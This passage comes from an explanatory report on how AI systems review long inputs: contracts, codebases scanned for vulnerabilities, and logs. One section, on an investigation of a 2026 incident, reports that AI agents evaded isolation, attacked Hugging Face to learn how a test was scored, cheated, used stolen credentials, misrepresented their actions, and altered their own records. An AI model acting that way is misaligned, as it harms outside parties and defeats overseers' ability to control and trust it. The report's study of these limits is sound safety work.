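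Larger pieces sometimes worked better. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.63 with pieces of 16,000 tokens and 0.55 with pieces of 2,000. Trying each size on five documents was enough to find the best size, and a reviewer could run the same small trial. The models date from 2024, and current ones can probably handle larger pieces.

### False alarms add up

A sweep gives the model many chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 percent of clean segments. In 500 clean segments, the expected number of false alarms is

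500 × 0.01 = 5

and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

So even a clean archive will almost certainly produce at least one false alarm. If the archive also contains five consent clauses and the model flags them all, it will raise about ten flags, and about five of them will be wrong. A review that searches for twelve kinds of evidence, with one sweep for each, would produce about 60 false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a single sweep below 5 percent, the model could wrongly flag only about one clean segment in 10,000.

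Errors in a contract archive are unlikely to be independent. If forty contracts share a template and the model misreads one of its clauses, it may wrongly flag all forty. The expected number of errors is still five, but because they are clustered, the chance of having none is higher than the formula gives. Clusters are also easier for a lawyer to dismiss, because after checking one copy, there is little left to check in the others.

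A buyer usually loses far less from five unnecessary checks than from one missed clause. A second model call can remove many false alarms, but it can also reject correct findings, as the panel in Duran and colleagues' system did when it received only an excerpt.

### Summaries of summaries

When there are too many partial answers to merge at once, a system can combine them in levels. It summarises each segment, then summarises groups of those summaries, until one summary covers the whole archive. A detail reaches the final summary only if it is kept at every level, so losses compound as they do in a cascade of filters.

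RAPTOR, a well-known system of this type, builds its summaries before it receives a question, then searches those summaries. In the tests by Theologitis and colleagues, it answered 12.1 percent of the CorpusQA questions. It failed on a question about how many people Dracula kills in Bram Stoker's novel, partly because its summaries of the *Demeter*'s voyage had dropped the names of the dead sailors and the size of the crew. A summariser that is given the question first can keep such details, but the system then has to reread the archive for each new question.

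### Models that write their own reading plan

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model decide how to divide the input. Their method works as follows:

1. The software stores the input as a variable in a Python programming environment. The main model receives only basic information, such as the input's length and its first few words.
2. The main model writes code to inspect, search or cut up the input.
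3. The code can call a model on each piece in a loop and store the answers in further variables.
4. The main model receives a short extract of whatever the code prints, then writes more code until it sets a final answer.

The table shows the results with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini reading the pieces. The search agent used BM25, and the compaction agent repeatedly summarised what it had read.

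| Test | Input tokens | Whole input | Search agent | Compaction agent | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 23K–4.2M | 24.0 | 22.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Questions over 1,000 documents | 6M–11M | 0.0 | 51.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG | 131K | 44.0 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32K | 0.1 | 24.7 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the 1,000 documents because they didn't fit in its context window, and the same limit hurt its results on some of the code questions. The last two tests, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, are more informative because their inputs did fit. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every line and count the results, so searching for relevant lines helps little. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to find all pairs of entries that meet a condition.

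Much of the gain on the first two tests comes from keeping the input outside the prompt. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 64.0 and 94.0 on them with the input in a file, slightly better than the recursive model, but it scored 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs. The recursive method seems most useful when nearly everything in the input matters to the answer, although this experiment used only 50 OOLONG questions and 20 OOLONG-Pairs questions.

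Later tests had mixed results. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) replaced the simple calls with full agents that have their own files and tools. With GPT-5, their system scored 81.4 percent on a version of OOLONG with inputs of up to four million tokens, compared with a published 71.8 percent for OpenAI's Codex agent. But in the CorpusQA tests, the original recursive method scored only 27.4 percent with the small Qwen model, which was better than most of the competing systems but far below R3Con's 70.6 percent.

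*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested the recursive method on two other open models. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 percent with the whole input and 60.0 with the recursive method. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1, but it had scored 0 because it presented the answers it found in the wrong format. In a simple needle test, both models scored perfectly with the whole input and lost 10 to 15 points with the recursive method. DeepSeek's average time per question also rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. These are single runs of 20 questions, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that the method can hurt performance when a model already reads the input well.

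Letting the called models make further calls doesn't reliably help either. Both of Wang's models did worse on OOLONG with a second level of calls. Zhang and colleagues found that three levels raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs to 76.0, but extra levels lowered the OOLONG score of Qwen3-Coder, which made more errors in its code.

A recursive model may also leave parts of the input unread. Zhang and colleagues observed that models often used background knowledge to decide which pieces to send to another model, and that a version unable to call other models resorted to keywords. A reviewer who needs full coverage should therefore check that the code loops over every segment.

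### Evidence that no single call contains

Separate reading works worst on cases like the booking contract, where the liability cap in clause 14 depends on a definition in clause 1 and an exception in Schedule 5. Suppose a sweep checks each segment for limits on liability. The call that reads clause 14 reports the cap. The call that reads clause 1 reports nothing, because the definition doesn't mention liability. Schedule 5 says that clause 14 does not apply, but the call that reads it doesn't have the text of clause 14, so it may also report nothing. The merging step would then receive only the cap, with no sign that anything is missing. Fukui's experiment with divided documents, described earlier, shows how large such losses can be.

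A sweep could in principle check combinations of segments, but 500 segments form 124,750 pairs, and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce more than 1,200 false alarms. The booking contract requires reading three segments together, and there are over 20 million possible groups of three. If the contract has cross-references, following them reduces the number of groups to check.

R3Con reads everything twice. A model first writes a short note on what each document contributes to the question, then rereads each document alongside the notes on all the others. Theologitis and colleagues illustrate this with the captain of the *Demeter*. In his last log entry, he writes that he will tie his hands to the wheel, and a newspaper later reports an unidentified body lashed to the helm. Neither document alone establishes that the captain died. With the notes from the first reading, the model made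 the connection, while all nine competing systems failed to account for the deaths on the ship. In the booking contract, a note that liability is capped "for any one Incident" would similarly give the model a reason to report the definition when it rereads clause 1.

Without these rounds of notes, R3Con's score on CorpusQA fell from 70.6 to 52.6 percent. However, the system rereads every document several times, and with thousands of segments the notes would themselves become a long input. The second round can also use the capped incidents only if the first round's notes include them. On Loong's legal documents, R3Con answered only 24.3 percent of the questions correctly, the same as a simple coding agent that used the same model.

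## How does an AI reviewer decide which files of a codebase to read?

An AI reviewer can choose which files to read by following the dependencies between them, as well as by searching for words. Code that uses a function from another file normally has to name that function, so software can collect these names without a language model and map which parts of the program depend on which. A contract reviewer has to guess many such links, because a definition can change the meaning of a clause forty pages away without mentioning it.

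### Following the links between files

Suppose an online shop's program includes these three files:

| File | What its code does |
|---|---|
| prices.py | Defines a function, "discount", that reduces a price by a given percentage |
| checkout.py | Looks up a voucher, always worth between 5 and 50 percent, and calls "discount" |
| partners.py | Reads a percentage from a partner company's spreadsheet and calls "discount" |

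The discount function in prices.py doesn't check that the percentage is between 0 and 100. This does no harm while only checkout.py calls it. But if someone at the partner company types 150 instead of 15, partners.py passes that number to the function, and a £40 item gets a price of −£20. A reviewer who opens only prices.py can see that the check is missing but can't tell whether it matters, and one who opens only partners.py may assume that the discount function does the checking.

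The most basic link between files is an import, a line that lets one file use code from another. A call graph is more detailed, with a point for each function and an arrow to every function it calls. Both link partners.py to prices.py, but they also link checkout.py to it in the same way. To tell the safe call from the unsafe one, the reviewer needs the data flow, the path a value takes from where it enters the program to where the program uses it. Here one percentage comes from a fixed list of vouchers and the other from a spreadsheet that outsiders can edit.

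A tool that follows links between functions has to limit how far it goes. If every function calls five others, three steps from one function lead to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 more. Some programs choose which function to call only while they are running, and a map built from the code's text can miss those calls. A function's code names the functions it calls but not its callers, so finding the callers means searching the whole codebase.

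A reviewer that chooses files by following a call graph can miss the evidence for some flaws. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 flaw in libvirt, a program for managing virtual machines. A function that changes a time limit lacked the line that rejects users with read-only access. Its other lines were all correct, and the evidence of the flaw was in similar functions elsewhere that included the missing line. A call graph may not connect those functions to the flawed one.

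A fixed rule, such as always fetching a function's callers and callees, would probably miss that evidence. *DREA* (2026) instead has a planning agent form a hypothesis about a possible flaw and request the code needed to test it. In the shop, the hypothesis "this percentage could exceed 100" would lead the agent to request the code that supplies percentages.

### Ranking every file in a project

A reviewer who has no hypothesis yet still needs a place to start. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain how Anthropic handled this when it used its model to look for unknown flaws in open-source software:

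1. Claude scores each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants might score 1, and one that processes data from the internet or checks users' identities might score 5.
2. Many copies of the model work in parallel. Each has the whole program but concentrates on a different file, and the files with the highest scores come first.
3. Each copy reads code, runs the program to test its suspicions, and reports either a flaw or that it found none.
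4. A final copy judges whether each reported flaw is real and important enough to matter.

A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000. Carlini and colleagues report thousands more flaws that they believe are of high or critical severity. Human contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases. However, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports 14 wrong severity ratings in a set of 27 findings, 13 of them too high.

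These figures cover only the flaws the model found. How many it missed depends partly on whether the agents examined the files with low scores. The description of the procedure doesn't give a score at which the agents stopped, or mention any check of the files at the bottom of the list. If the agents worked through the whole list, the ranking affected only the order. If they stopped partway, no agent concentrated on the remaining files, and the number of flaws in them is unknown. That number could be large even if such flaws are rare. Suppose 500 of a project's 10,000 files score 4 or 5, and one in ten of those has a flaw, which makes 50 flaws. If only one in 200 of the other 9,500 files has a flaw, they contain about 48 more.

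The agents could also open other files, so they might still read a file with a low score. An agent assigned to partners.py would probably follow the call and open prices.py. It might be less likely to open a settings file that sets the largest voucher at 500 percent instead of 50. That file "only defines constants" and would presumably score 1.

The ranking may also work better for some flaws than for others. Anthropic concentrated on memory-safety errors, in which a program uses memory it shouldn't, partly because software can confirm them automatically. Code that processes outside data is a natural place to look for these errors, but a missing permission check, like the one in libvirt, can be in a function that looks like routine administration.

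### Why a count of flaws doesn't measure recall

According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model is very likely better at finding vulnerabilities, but its recall is unknown because nobody knows how many the browser had. Recall would be 90 percent if there were about 300 and 9 percent if there were about 3,000.

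Benchmarks get around this by using flaws that people have already found and fixed. Testers give the reviewer a version of the program from before the fix and count how many of the known flaws it finds. The total is then known only for recorded flaws. If the reviewer finds a real flaw that nobody had recorded, the benchmark usually counts it as a false alarm. Armillotta and colleagues therefore treat their number of detections as a lower bound and their number of false alarms as an upper bound. Measured recall can also be too high, because these are flaws that people managed to find, and models may have learned about the published fixes in training.

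In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tested them first on 265 known flaws of eight types, then on the current versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, where the total number of flaws was unknown. The table adds up the agents' results across programming languages.

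| Result | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws found | 165 of 265 (62%) | 192 of 265 (72%) |
| Share of warnings that matched a known flaw | 46% | 31% |
| Warnings on current projects | 44 | 131 |
| Of these, judged to be real flaws | 35 | 28 |

Claude Code found a larger share of the known flaws, but Codex found more apparently real flaws in the current projects with a third as many warnings. The second result is somewhat suspect because Codex also judged the warnings, including its own. People checked 621 of the judgments across all the tools in the study and agreed with 94 percent, but the remaining errors could still favour Codex.

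The 35 flaws also can't be used to measure Codex's recall, the share of all flaws that it finds. In the Linux kernel's audio code, about 1.25 million lines, Codex gave two warnings and both were judged correct, but this doesn't show how many other flaws it missed.

### Reviewing a proposed change

Programmers usually review each other's work one change at a time. The reviewer receives the changed lines, so nobody has to rank the whole project, but someone still has to select the surrounding code. If a programmer proposes adding partners.py to the shop, the reviewer automatically sees the new call to "discount", but not prices.py, which lacks the check and isn't part of the change.

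*VulContextBench*, by a separate team with the same first two surnames (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), measured how much the surrounding code matters. The team collected 111 code changes from 83 projects, each of which introduced a known flaw. An annotator marked the code needed to explain each flaw, including the place where it does harm, the route by which outside data reaches that place and any definitions the flaw depends on. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27 percent of samples when it had only the changed lines, and in 75 percent when it also had all the marked code.

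Extra context can also make an AI reviewer worse. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight models proposed changes from a set of 350 and compared their comments with those of the original human reviewers. Given the changed lines and a short summary, the models found 15 to 31 percent of the issues the humans had raised. All eight did worse when software added related code, and worse still when it added information about the tests.

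Kumar attributes this to diluted attention, but the shortest version was 2,000 tokens and the longest only about 2,500. Models handle far longer inputs well, so a more likely explanation is that the software added the wrong material. Consistent with this, *AACR-Bench* (2026) identifies irrelevant code returned by searches as a significant cause of wrong review comments.

The human comments in Kumar's benchmark are probably an incomplete list of what was wrong with each change, as were the comments in the scientific reviews that Kim and colleagues compared, so Kumar's percentages don't quite measure recall either. Kumar also gives two conflicting figures for the share of changes whose problems involve other files, 26 percent in the text and 12 percent in a table, so it is hard to tell how much the benchmark tests file selection.

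### Opening the right code and recognising the flaw

Armillotta and colleagues measured separately how often their system, Antaeus, selected the flawed code and how often it then recognised the flaw. Antaeus looks for failures to control who may do or see what, such as the missing line in libvirt. It first discards functions that contain no security-related keywords. It then shortens each remaining function to its opening line and the names of the functions it calls, so a model can rank many more of them at once.

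Across 35 projects, with a separate pass for each of two kinds of flaw, this selection reduced about 187,000 functions to 6,100 and kept all 35 functions with known flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 then examined every selected function and found 20 of the 35 flaws in at least one of three runs, with an average of about 17 per run. All 15 misses therefore happened after selection. The selection could still miss flawed functions in other projects, since a filter that keeps 92 percent of them would keep all 35 about one time in twenty.

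Much of the difficulty in recognising a flaw came from missing context, so choosing what to show with each function is a second selection problem. Opus 4.7 found only 9 flaws when it received each function alone. Antaeus adds the code of the functions that each function calls directly and a description of the whole program, including its users and what it has to protect. The model found 13 flaws with only the description and 11 with only the nearby code. It found the libvirt flaw only when it had the description.

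Agents that chose what to read on their own did worse. Opus 4.7 found 5 flaws and Opus 4.8 found 7. With Antaeus's ranked list of functions, they found 13 and 9 respectively, but they still didn't examine every function on the list. Codex with GPT-5.4 found no flaws with or without the list.

The higher recall came with many more false alarms. Antaeus raised 1,732, or about 87 for each known flaw it found, while Opus 4.8 working alone raised 240, or about 34 per flaw. A final step had already cut the Antaeus total from 2,309 by dropping any complaint that applies equally to most similar operations in the same project. This step removed none of the known flaws, but it could remove a real one that programmers had repeated throughout a project.

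*VulContextBench* uses another method to separate opening the necessary code from recognising it. Following *ContextBench* (2026), its software records which lines an agent opens and compares them with the lines the agent finally cites as evidence. The table shows what percentage of the code marked as necessary the agent opened and what percentage it cited. The last column shows how often the agent correctly judged that the change introduced a flaw.

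| Model | Opened | Cited | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.1 | 36.2 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.8 | 33.6 | 62.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.7 | 32.3 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.4 | 13.6 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.3 | 12.9 | 46.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.1 | 8.9 | 17.1 |

Every model opened most of the necessary code, and the one that opened the least had the most correct verdicts, so opening more files would probably not have helped much. But an agent that leaves a line out of its evidence hasn't necessarily overlooked it. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited very little and still reached the right verdict three times out of four, so it may just write short reports. The verdicts are also weak evidence of understanding. All 111 changes were flawed, so an agent that called every change flawed without reading it would score 100 percent, and the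 benchmark can't measure false alarms.

The agents were particularly poor at citing definitions that the changed code relied on from elsewhere in the project. Even if we ignore how they labelled their evidence, they cited on average 24 percent of the code in these definitions, compared with 62 percent of the code that introduced the flaw. These definitions serve much the same purpose as the definition of "Incident" in the booking contract.

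*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test of locating flaws. The agent receives a published description of a flaw and has to report, to within five lines, where outside data enters the program and where the harm occurs. The best of nine combinations of model and agent software succeeded on 7 of the 31 most difficult flaws. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, so the test provides little evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

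In 27 percent of 347 failures, the agent named neither of the right files. In 30 percent, it named at least one right file but no right line, and in another 32 percent, it located only one of the two places. Ji and colleagues judged only what the agents reported, so in some of the "wrong file" failures, the agent may have opened the right file but not reported it.

Agents were also worse at tracing a flaw backwards. When told where outside data entered, the best combination named the file containing the harmful operation 51 percent of the time. When told where the harm occurred, the best combination named the file containing the entry point only 30 percent of the time. This fits the way code is written, since a function names the functions it calls but not the ones that call it.

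A search model can be good at finding the right files but poor at finding the right lines. In *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), the model that was best at finding files returned about 71 percent of the relevant ones in its top 20 results. It ranked fourth on overlap with the relevant lines, and even the best score for lines was below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In one case from the project-scale study, Codex and Claude Code both searched the right file and still missed the flaw. A function in the file, which was more than 17,000 lines long, reserved memory using the project's own function for this and, in one situation, never released it. Both agents searched the file for functions that reserve memory, but neither identified the relevant one. Across the C and C++ flaws, about nine in ten of their misses occurred because they didn't recognise what such a function did or didn't examine a place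 where the program called it.

When the researchers gave the agents a list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, Codex found 90 percent of 50 known flaws of this type, up from 68 percent, and Claude Code found 96 percent, up from 80 percent. A programmer who knows the project could often write such a list in an afternoon, but only for a type of flaw that someone has already thought to look for.

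## What gets missed when logs are filtered before review?

Logs are the records that software writes while it runs. After a failure or an attack, investigators usually search them for signs of trouble and read the text around the matches. They may then see accurately what went wrong but learn little about what led to it. The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is unusually good evidence of this problem because the investigators started with a filtered set of records, measured how much it left out, and later received nearly all of the rest.

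### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

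Each agent left a transcript of its reasoning and actions, often many millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about six weeks of full-time work to read a transcript of five million tokens. The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts. If transcripts were typically that long, one person would need roughly 160 years to read them all.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the company to choose the transcripts. OpenAI also gave them a separate record of the agents' messages. The full record had about 20 million entries, and the investigators worked with the 1.2 million that had the usual form of a message. Most of these were fragments of files, but about 63,000 were ordinary messages. An OpenAI researcher helped them examine the other 18.8 million entries, which did not look like deliberate communication.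 A random sample suggested that over 90 percent of those entries came from agents trying to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, so the same filter would have been a poor choice for a study of cheating.

### A search for signs of intrusion

By the end of the first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the vulnerabilities that the agents used. This was a sensible way to find out how the attack worked, but the investigators also had to explain how the agents reasoned, how they collaborated and whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour. A transcript can help answer those questions even if it contains no sign of intrusion.

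They used the message record to check how much of the agents' activity the set covered. During the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and had a model search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the model found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more closely for the writers of the same 15 and found six. It then did the same with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25 percent of those to the set. The search had probably missed a few writers, and OpenAI estimated that the set covered roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity.

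The difference between three and six shows that the check could fail too. Both searches looked for the same messages in the same transcripts, so if the second was right, the first missed at least half of what it could have found. When a reviewer can't find who wrote a message, the transcripts may be incomplete or the search may have missed the writer.

The set's coverage was also low for a targeted search. The 285 transcripts were about 22 percent of the 1,300 the investigators eventually had, so a random 285 would on average have included the writers of about 22 percent of the attack-related messages. The search for signs of intrusion did only slightly better. OpenAI may have wanted clear examples of each step rather than full coverage, and its own investigation was still under way.

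It is unclear why the search returned so few of the relevant transcripts. A later search for just one of its indicators, the location of the agents' message board, returned almost 1,200 transcripts. OpenAI may have searched only some of its records the first time, or kept only transcripts that matched several indicators.

### What the broader search added

Before the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every transcript of the test from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the message board and came from either of the two models known to have taken part. It returned 1,074 transcripts from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The search did not require an attack, so it also found agents that had only planned, helped or read messages. The new set overlapped with the earlier one, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts. That total implies that roughly a hundred of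 the earlier transcripts did not match the new search, so each search found some that the other missed.

The investigators then sampled another 100 messages. This time, for 93 of them, the model found the exact action that wrote the message. It linked six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, in some cases because the transcript ended too early or a stretch was missing. It could not trace the remaining message at all. (The itemised list in the appendix has seven messages linked only to an agent, so it adds up to 101.) Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the message board. Because of the gaps within transcripts, they believe the set recorded only a bit over 90 percent of that activity.

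These percentages apply only to the message board. OpenAI selected the transcripts because they mentioned the board, and the investigators tested the selection with messages from the board, so both steps would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. The investigators found some communication elsewhere, which they think was a small minority. The early set offers some protection against missing such an agent, because several of its indicators were unrelated to the board.

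All the graphs and most of the analysis in the published report come from the larger set. After the second visit, the investigators knew that the agents had collaborated but were still very unsure how sophisticated the collaboration was. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they could work out who had written and read each message. They used this to reconstruct the history of several large projects in which agents tried to get passing scores on impossible tasks. The attack had grown out of one of these projects. The investigators also learned that some agents had made small test changes to their own records.

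The investigators first thought that a word in many of the messages referred to a phase of a project. They later learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. They had received the full message record at the end of the first visit, but the messages were terse and hard to understand without the surrounding reasoning, most of which was in transcripts they did not yet have.

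### Twelve sweeps

The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves, so they ran twelve AI sweeps over the full set, eight of which they had developed on the smaller set. The sweeps looked for behaviour such as joining the attack, helping other agents with no clear benefit to the agent's own task, or considering whether to alert a human. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript one context window at a time, listed the most relevant entries, if any, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent based on the same model then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked more closely at some transcripts and wrote a report.

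The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these sweeps. At five million tokens per transcript, a sweep would cover 6.5 billion tokens. OpenAI first allowed the investigators to process 40 million tokens a minute, so one sweep would take nearly three hours. By the third visit it had raised the limit to 400 million, which would cut the time to about 16 minutes.

One sweep found 96 transcripts with clear examples of the target behaviour, but missed several cases that the investigators knew of from other work. They think it missed them mainly because the behaviour was complex and hard for the model to follow, although some of the evidence may have been in the missing parts of the transcripts. An earlier sweep for a broader kind of behaviour also missed such cases, which were found only in follow-up analysis.

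The results also depended on how the model interpreted the question. For a related behaviour, a sweep using a narrow definition flagged at least 20 percent of the agents. Earlier estimates, using looser definitions that also counted some similar behaviour, were around 50 percent.

Some conclusions hold even if the filter misses many cases. The sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits. Three to six were genuine, and none of those agents acted on the idea. If the sweep found only half of the genuine cases, the true number would be six to twelve, still very few of the 1,200 agents. The claim that no agent ever tried to alert anyone would be much less certain.

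### A thousand pages of analysis

The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could not check them all. The reports were often hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. On the third visit, the investigators had no time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. The sweeps discarded no transcripts, but most of their output was then filtered by importance ratings and by what three people had time to read.

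The investigators tried to spot-check the work, but some errors went unnoticed for a while. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a graph. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An open-ended search for interesting behaviour was the closest the investigation came to looking for problems nobody had named. It produced many false claims but also uncovered some real conflicts between agents.

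GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it read about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials and misrepresented what it was doing, but GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI review is of limited value if the reviewer has the same bias. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review this case, it suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because the other agents had approved it.

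About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that analyzed the logs. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have detected any lies.

Some results are much easier to check than others. A message traced to its writer comes with the exact place in the transcript, so a person can confirm it quickly. Event times are a little harder to check. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from clock readings that the agents had come across. To test the estimates, they hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst error was about nine hours. The known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered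 places where estimating was easy. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were at most a few minutes off.

Claims about motives are the hardest to verify. A model labeled the reasons that 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour, and concluded that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The result agrees with much of the other evidence, but the exact number is less reliable than the count of traced messages.

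Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors, but they also say that a similar investigation in the time they had would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. Both judgments seem right, given the length of the transcripts. Without AI's unreliable reading of all 1,300 transcripts, people could realistically have read only a very small part of them, with no sweeps to show what the rest contained.

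### Finding the cause of an ordinary failure

Most reviews of logs concern more ordinary problems, such as a payment service that stops responding. Engineers must find the root cause, the fault that set off the others. Their evidence, called telemetry, consists mainly of records of events and messages (logs), regular measurements such as memory use (metrics), and records of how a request passed between parts of the system (traces). A slow database can make dozens of healthy services look faulty, so telemetry usually contains many alarming entries that are only effects of the root cause.

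*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was the first widely used test of whether language models can diagnose failures from telemetry. It contains 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. For each failure, the model is given a half-hour period and has to identify the component that failed, the time it failed, the cause, or some combination of these.

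The telemetry was far too long for any model's context window, so the researchers cut it to about 100,000 tokens in two ways. Both kept only the first reading in each minute and 53 of the 1,263 types of measurement. When software chose the 53 types at random from across the files, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 3.88 percent of the failures. When engineers chose those most helpful for finding causes, it solved 5.37 percent. It did best, at 11.34 percent, when it could write programs to search the full telemetry.

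These scores are old, but they suggest that choosing better measurements was not enough. Keeping only the first reading of each minute may partly explain the low scores, since a 20-second spike has only a one-in-three chance of including that reading. Letting the model write programs also caused problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely recovered from errors in its code, and its score fell from 7.16 percent with the engineers' selection to 2.69 percent when it wrote programs.

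The benchmark also leaves out some of the hardest cases, because Xu and colleagues removed failures whose cause engineers could not identify from the telemetry. In practice, a system may never have recorded the event that caused a failure, so even a perfect reading of the full log would not find it.

Later scores are better but still low. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, ran the original program-writing agent with the newer GPT-5.2. Their percentages for each system work out to 74 of the 335 failures solved, or 22 percent. They found that the agent often did not examine all the files and tended to choose the first anomaly it found. *DataTrace* (2026), which describes a similar test for faults in data, reports that even strong models solve well under half of the *OpenRCA* cases.

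### Keeping the signal without finding the cause

Half an hour of *OpenRCA* telemetry is about two gigabytes, so Gopal and Krishnan used a program to select what GPT-5.2 would read first. The program worked out what was unusual for each measurement on that day, then extracted the unusual readings from the half-hour. GPT-5.2 read these and could also look up logs and traces.

In 69 of 70 failures in one installation of the online market, this filter kept at least one unusual reading from the faulty component. In 65, it kept one from within a minute of the failure's true starting time. GPT-5.2 still solved only 12 of the 70. By the measure used earlier, selection recall was close to perfect, and nearly all the losses came after selection.

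That comparison slightly underrates the model, because an unusual reading from the faulty component does not necessarily identify it as the cause. Suppose a system takes 30 readings of each of 1,000 measurements every half-hour, and the filter keeps the highest 5 percent of each day's readings. It will keep about 1,500 readings in an average half-hour even if nothing has gone wrong. The faulty component is almost certain to appear among them, along with many healthy ones.

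Cutting a log into periods can also create misleading evidence. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the earliest anomaly as the likely cause. In a second installation of the market, the model placed 53 percent of its fault start times on the edge of the half-hour, where no fault could have begun. The researchers suggest that the first readings in a period were often still abnormal from the previous fault. After they deleted the instruction, the share fell to 15 percent and the number of solved cases rose from 11 to 19 out of 78. This result comes from a single run, and they did not test their explanation directly.

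Knowledge of the particular system helped more. The researchers had a model study the failures in the first installation, with the answers supplied, and write rules for recognising each kind of fault. With those rules, GPT-5.2 solved 28 of the 78 failures in the second installation. It solved 15 with rules that the model wrote from only the names of the faults and measurements. Another system, RCAFlow, similarly depends on this kind of knowledge. Its published percentages work out to 130 of the 335 *OpenRCA* failures solved with a file of fault-handling rules and 40 without it.

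### Short lists of suspects

Some systems discard much more before the model starts reading. GALA, for example, uses statistics to rank the components and then has a model reorder and explain the ranking. When Gopal and Krishnan reconstructed the statistical step on the same 70 failures, it included the true cause in only 14, so the whole system could identify the cause in at most about 20 percent of them.

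*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports a similar limit for DecompRCA, which passes at most 15 candidates to the model. The true cause was among them in 57.8 percent of cases. The paper also describes a system that follows fixed troubleshooting procedures, only four of which include a step for reading logs. With one of the models, the system chose a general procedure without that step in 69 of 90 cases. A procedure can therefore leave out a whole type of evidence even when no filter has removed it.

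Researchers disagree about the remedy. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* argues for simple agents that can explore the telemetry freely, and claims that they beat more elaborate hand-built systems. In *EviRCA* (2026), a fixed program turns the telemetry into short summaries called evidence cards, and the model must diagnose the failure from those alone, without reading the raw data or running code. The program extracts evidence consistently, which should make errors easier to trace. A free agent can go back for more evidence, but the agents that Gopal and Krishnan observed often stopped before opening every file.

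### Right answers with missing evidence

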